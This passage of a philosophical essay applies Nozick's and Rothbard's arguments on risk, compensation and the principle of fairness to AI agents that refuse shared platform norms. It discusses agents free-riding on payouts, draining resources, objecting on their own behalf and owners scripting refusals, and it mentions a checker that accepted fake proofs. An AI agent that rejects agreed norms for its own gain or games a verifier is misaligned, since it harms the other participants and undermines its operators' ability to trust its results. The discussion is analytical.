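Nozick says that if a society could ban risky activities by people without liability insurance, it would have to help those who couldn't afford the insurance. By the same argument, if a platform demands a deposit of 60 points and an honest owner can raise only 30, the signers might have to cover the rest. But the owner would then lose only 30 points of its own after a breach, which wouldn't deter it if it could gain 60. The signers would need some way to recover the other 30 points from it later.

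### Rothbard's objection

In *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*, a chapter of *The Ethics of Liberty*, Rothbard argues that people may use force only against someone who is openly violating another person's rights. He sees no limit to the force that risk alone could justify. A government could ban alcohol because drinkers commit more crimes and "compensate" the drinkers with grape juice, or it could lock up a whole group because its members have a high crime rate.

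He also does not think that compensation makes a violation permissible. Nobody may break into a house and smash the furniture just because they are willing to pay for it. The right amount is also impossible to know, because people value things differently and can lie about how much. A committed anarchist might refuse any payment for having to live under a state.

Rothbard also asks why only the dominant agency should decide what is too risky. Independents could regard the agency as the greater danger, particularly if no competitors keep it in check. An AI company might say the same about a large gatekeeper that blocks its agents.

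Nozick partly answers this. The duty to compensate makes bans expensive, so people have less reason to ban things that threaten them only slightly. He also wouldn't let the agency ban every unfamiliar method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* adds that his minimal state imposes no taxes and forces nobody to subscribe. But it does stop people who deal with its clients from using protection agencies it doesn't supervise.

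The furniture example also differs from Nozick's case because the intruder damages someone else's property, while the agency stops someone from endangering its clients. Rothbard has to show that stopping a serious risk violates rights. If it doesn't, the payment makes up for a disadvantage and doesn't have to excuse a wrong.

Rothbard thinks risks are measurable only when similar random events recur many times, as in a lottery. Software comes closer to meeting this condition than people do, since a tester can run the same agent thousands of times and count its failures. The resulting failure rate may stop being valid when the owner changes the model or other agents learn to manipulate it. But it still gives a platform better grounds for a ban than a general fear of unfamiliar agents does.

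His worry about who decides is harder to answer. Nozick admits that two groups may each consider the other's methods dangerous, and that their disagreement may extend "all the way up the ladder of procedures". Signers could publish their evidence and let an outside arbitrator review a ban. But a non-signer may reject the arbitrator too, and the signers would then be relying on their greater power to enforce the ban.

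### Damage that many agents cause together

An agent that crashes a shared server on purpose is an easier case. Rothbard would let the server's owner stop the agent because it interferes with the owner's property. Nozick would too, and in his view the signers wouldn't owe the agent compensation for giving up the attack.

The two are less helpful when no single agent does serious damage. Suppose a lake can supply 1,000 litres an hour, and 200 agents each take 10. Together they take twice what the lake can supply, but no single agent's share would matter on its own. Nozick says people may act together to stop a dangerous total, but nobody is entitled to choose which individual acts may continue. Those responsible could agree on a limit and distribute permits by lottery. But each would then do better by staying out of the agreement, which is the original problem of the non-signer.

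His discussion of pollution offers a partial solution. A polluting activity should continue only if those who benefit would be willing to compensate those it harms. Suppose the refuser in the five-agent project drains 20 points before the payout. Each agent then receives 12 points instead of 16, so the four signers lose 16 points in total and the refuser loses 4. The drain meets this condition only if it is worth more than 20 points to the refuser.

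This test gives an answer even if no one has signed a norm. Someone still has to measure the damage and collect the money, and Nozick suggests lawsuits on behalf of many victims who each suffered a small harm.

### Whether accepting a benefit creates a debt

The refuser that takes 16 points doesn't damage anything, so the arguments about risk don't justify forcing it to contribute. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart and the political philosopher John Rawls offer another possible justification. According to their principle of fairness, as Nozick states it, people who restrict their freedom in a just scheme that benefits everyone have a right to the same restraint from those who benefit. Someone who accepts the benefits can owe that restraint without having agreed to cooperate.

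The principle fits the five-agent project well. The refuser wants the others to keep contributing, because it would lose its 16 points if they stopped. It wants a scheme that works only because others do what it refuses to do. It also can't complain that contributing would leave it worse off than having no scheme, since it would still net 10 points instead of nothing.

Nozick's best-known counterexample is a neighbourhood with a public address system. You and 364 other adults live there, and the neighbours assign each person one day to play records, tell stories and read the news. You sometimes open your window and enjoy the broadcasts, and after 138 days your turn comes. Nozick thinks you have no obligation to give up the day, especially if you would rather have had no broadcasts than spend a day running them.

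Defenders could limit the principle of fairness to people who gain more than they contribute. Nozick still objects that someone who barely gains might have to do as much as someone who gains enormously. He adds that a person might want the group to adopt a different scheme, and helping with the existing one would make it harder to change. An agent that objects to a norm and wants a better one is in this position.

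He also compares the principle to throwing books into people's houses and then demanding payment. This example is strongest when people can't avoid the benefit. Defenders can reply that taking a benefit deliberately is different from merely receiving it. An agent that claims its 16 points every round seems closer to a customer who leaves without paying.

The operator could make this distinction clearer by letting an agent decline its payout. If the fifth agent did so, the four contributors would net 10 points each, as if they had excluded it. The agent would owe nothing, and its refusal would no longer hurt them. If it kept claiming a share, the argument that it owes a contribution would be much stronger. People can't decline some benefits, such as cleaner air, so the principle remains weaker in those cases.

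Even if the refuser owes a contribution, Nozick denies that the others may automatically force it to make one. Some obligations don't include a right to enforce them. For example, if you promise not to force someone to help you, and only then do they promise to help, they have a duty that you may not enforce. The signers would therefore need a further argument to justify fining the refuser. They need less justification to restrict its share if they own the project and may decide how to divide the proceeds.

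Nozick's view of exchange also limits what a holdout may charge for its signature. In his example, a neighbour threatens to put up an ugly building only so that others will pay him not to. Nozick thinks the neighbour may charge only for what he gives up, which is nothing, since he never wanted the building. An agent that would otherwise sign, but refuses just to get a payment, is in a similar position. An owner who really prefers the 16 points could bargain for more. Rothbard rejects this distinction and would let both charge any price the others accept.

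### Whose refusal it is

When an AI agent refuses to sign a norm, it is less clear whose consent is missing than when a person refuses. The agent may act for both the company that runs it and the user who gives it tasks, and it may also produce objections of its own.

The strongest case for counting only the company's consent is that the company can take responsibility. It chooses the agent's instructions, can promise to change them, and has money to pay for a breach. Stastny and colleagues also treat the competing interests as those of the people or companies that deploy agents. If agents could refuse on their own behalf, a company might avoid its obligations by running agents that always object. An agent acting for a company shouldn't have a right that the company lacks, by the same reasoning that limits Nozick's protective agency.

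But the company that develops an agent may sign an agreement its users never saw. A user who needs an agent to read websites aloud may lose access because the company accepted a strict limit on requests. The user bears the disadvantage, so under Nozick's principle any compensation would go to the user, perhaps as an exemption from the limit. The company could answer that users accept its terms when they choose its product. This answer is more convincing if users can easily switch to another product.

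A user's wishes don't settle the matter either. OpenAI argues that robots.txt may not apply to fetches that a person requests, but users can't give an agent permission to overload somebody else's server, because they don't have that permission themselves.

Counting the system's own refusal requires a reason to think that it can have rights. Nozick considers the traits people usually base rights on, such as sentience, rationality, free will and the ability to act on moral principles, and adds the ability to guide one's life by some overall conception of it. Vallentyne describes the requirement as, roughly, the ability to make free and rational choices in line with a conception of the good life that one has chosen on reflection. These are mental abilities, and neither description mentions biology. If an AI system had them, its owner couldn't dismiss its refusal just because it is a program.

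Whether an agent signed or refused a norm isn't enough to establish whether it may be bound by that norm. Nozick points out that we can't tell from a being's ability to accept limits which limits others should observe towards it. He also asks how differently we could legitimately treat people if they forgot everything each night. Even if they happened to continue a coherent plan every morning, he says, they wouldn't be leading the same sort of life as someone who remembered it. Many agents start each task without remembering the last one, though developers can give them records to read. On Nozick's account, such records might not be enough for an agent to lead that sort of life, because it also has to shape its plans over time.

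An AI system's stated objection may come from its owner, who can write "refuse this agreement" into its instructions. Signers could test whether the system still objects when it has neutral instructions and the question is reworded. Consistent objections would be better evidence of a stable disposition, but they wouldn't show that the system is conscious or has its own life to plan.

Signers can learn from an agent's objection without settling whether the agent has rights. The agents that protested in DeepMind's theorem-proving experiment were right that the checker accepted fake proofs. If an agent refuses a norm because it believes following the norm would crash a server, the signers should check whether this is true. If it is, they have a reason to change the norm whether or not the agent's consent counts.
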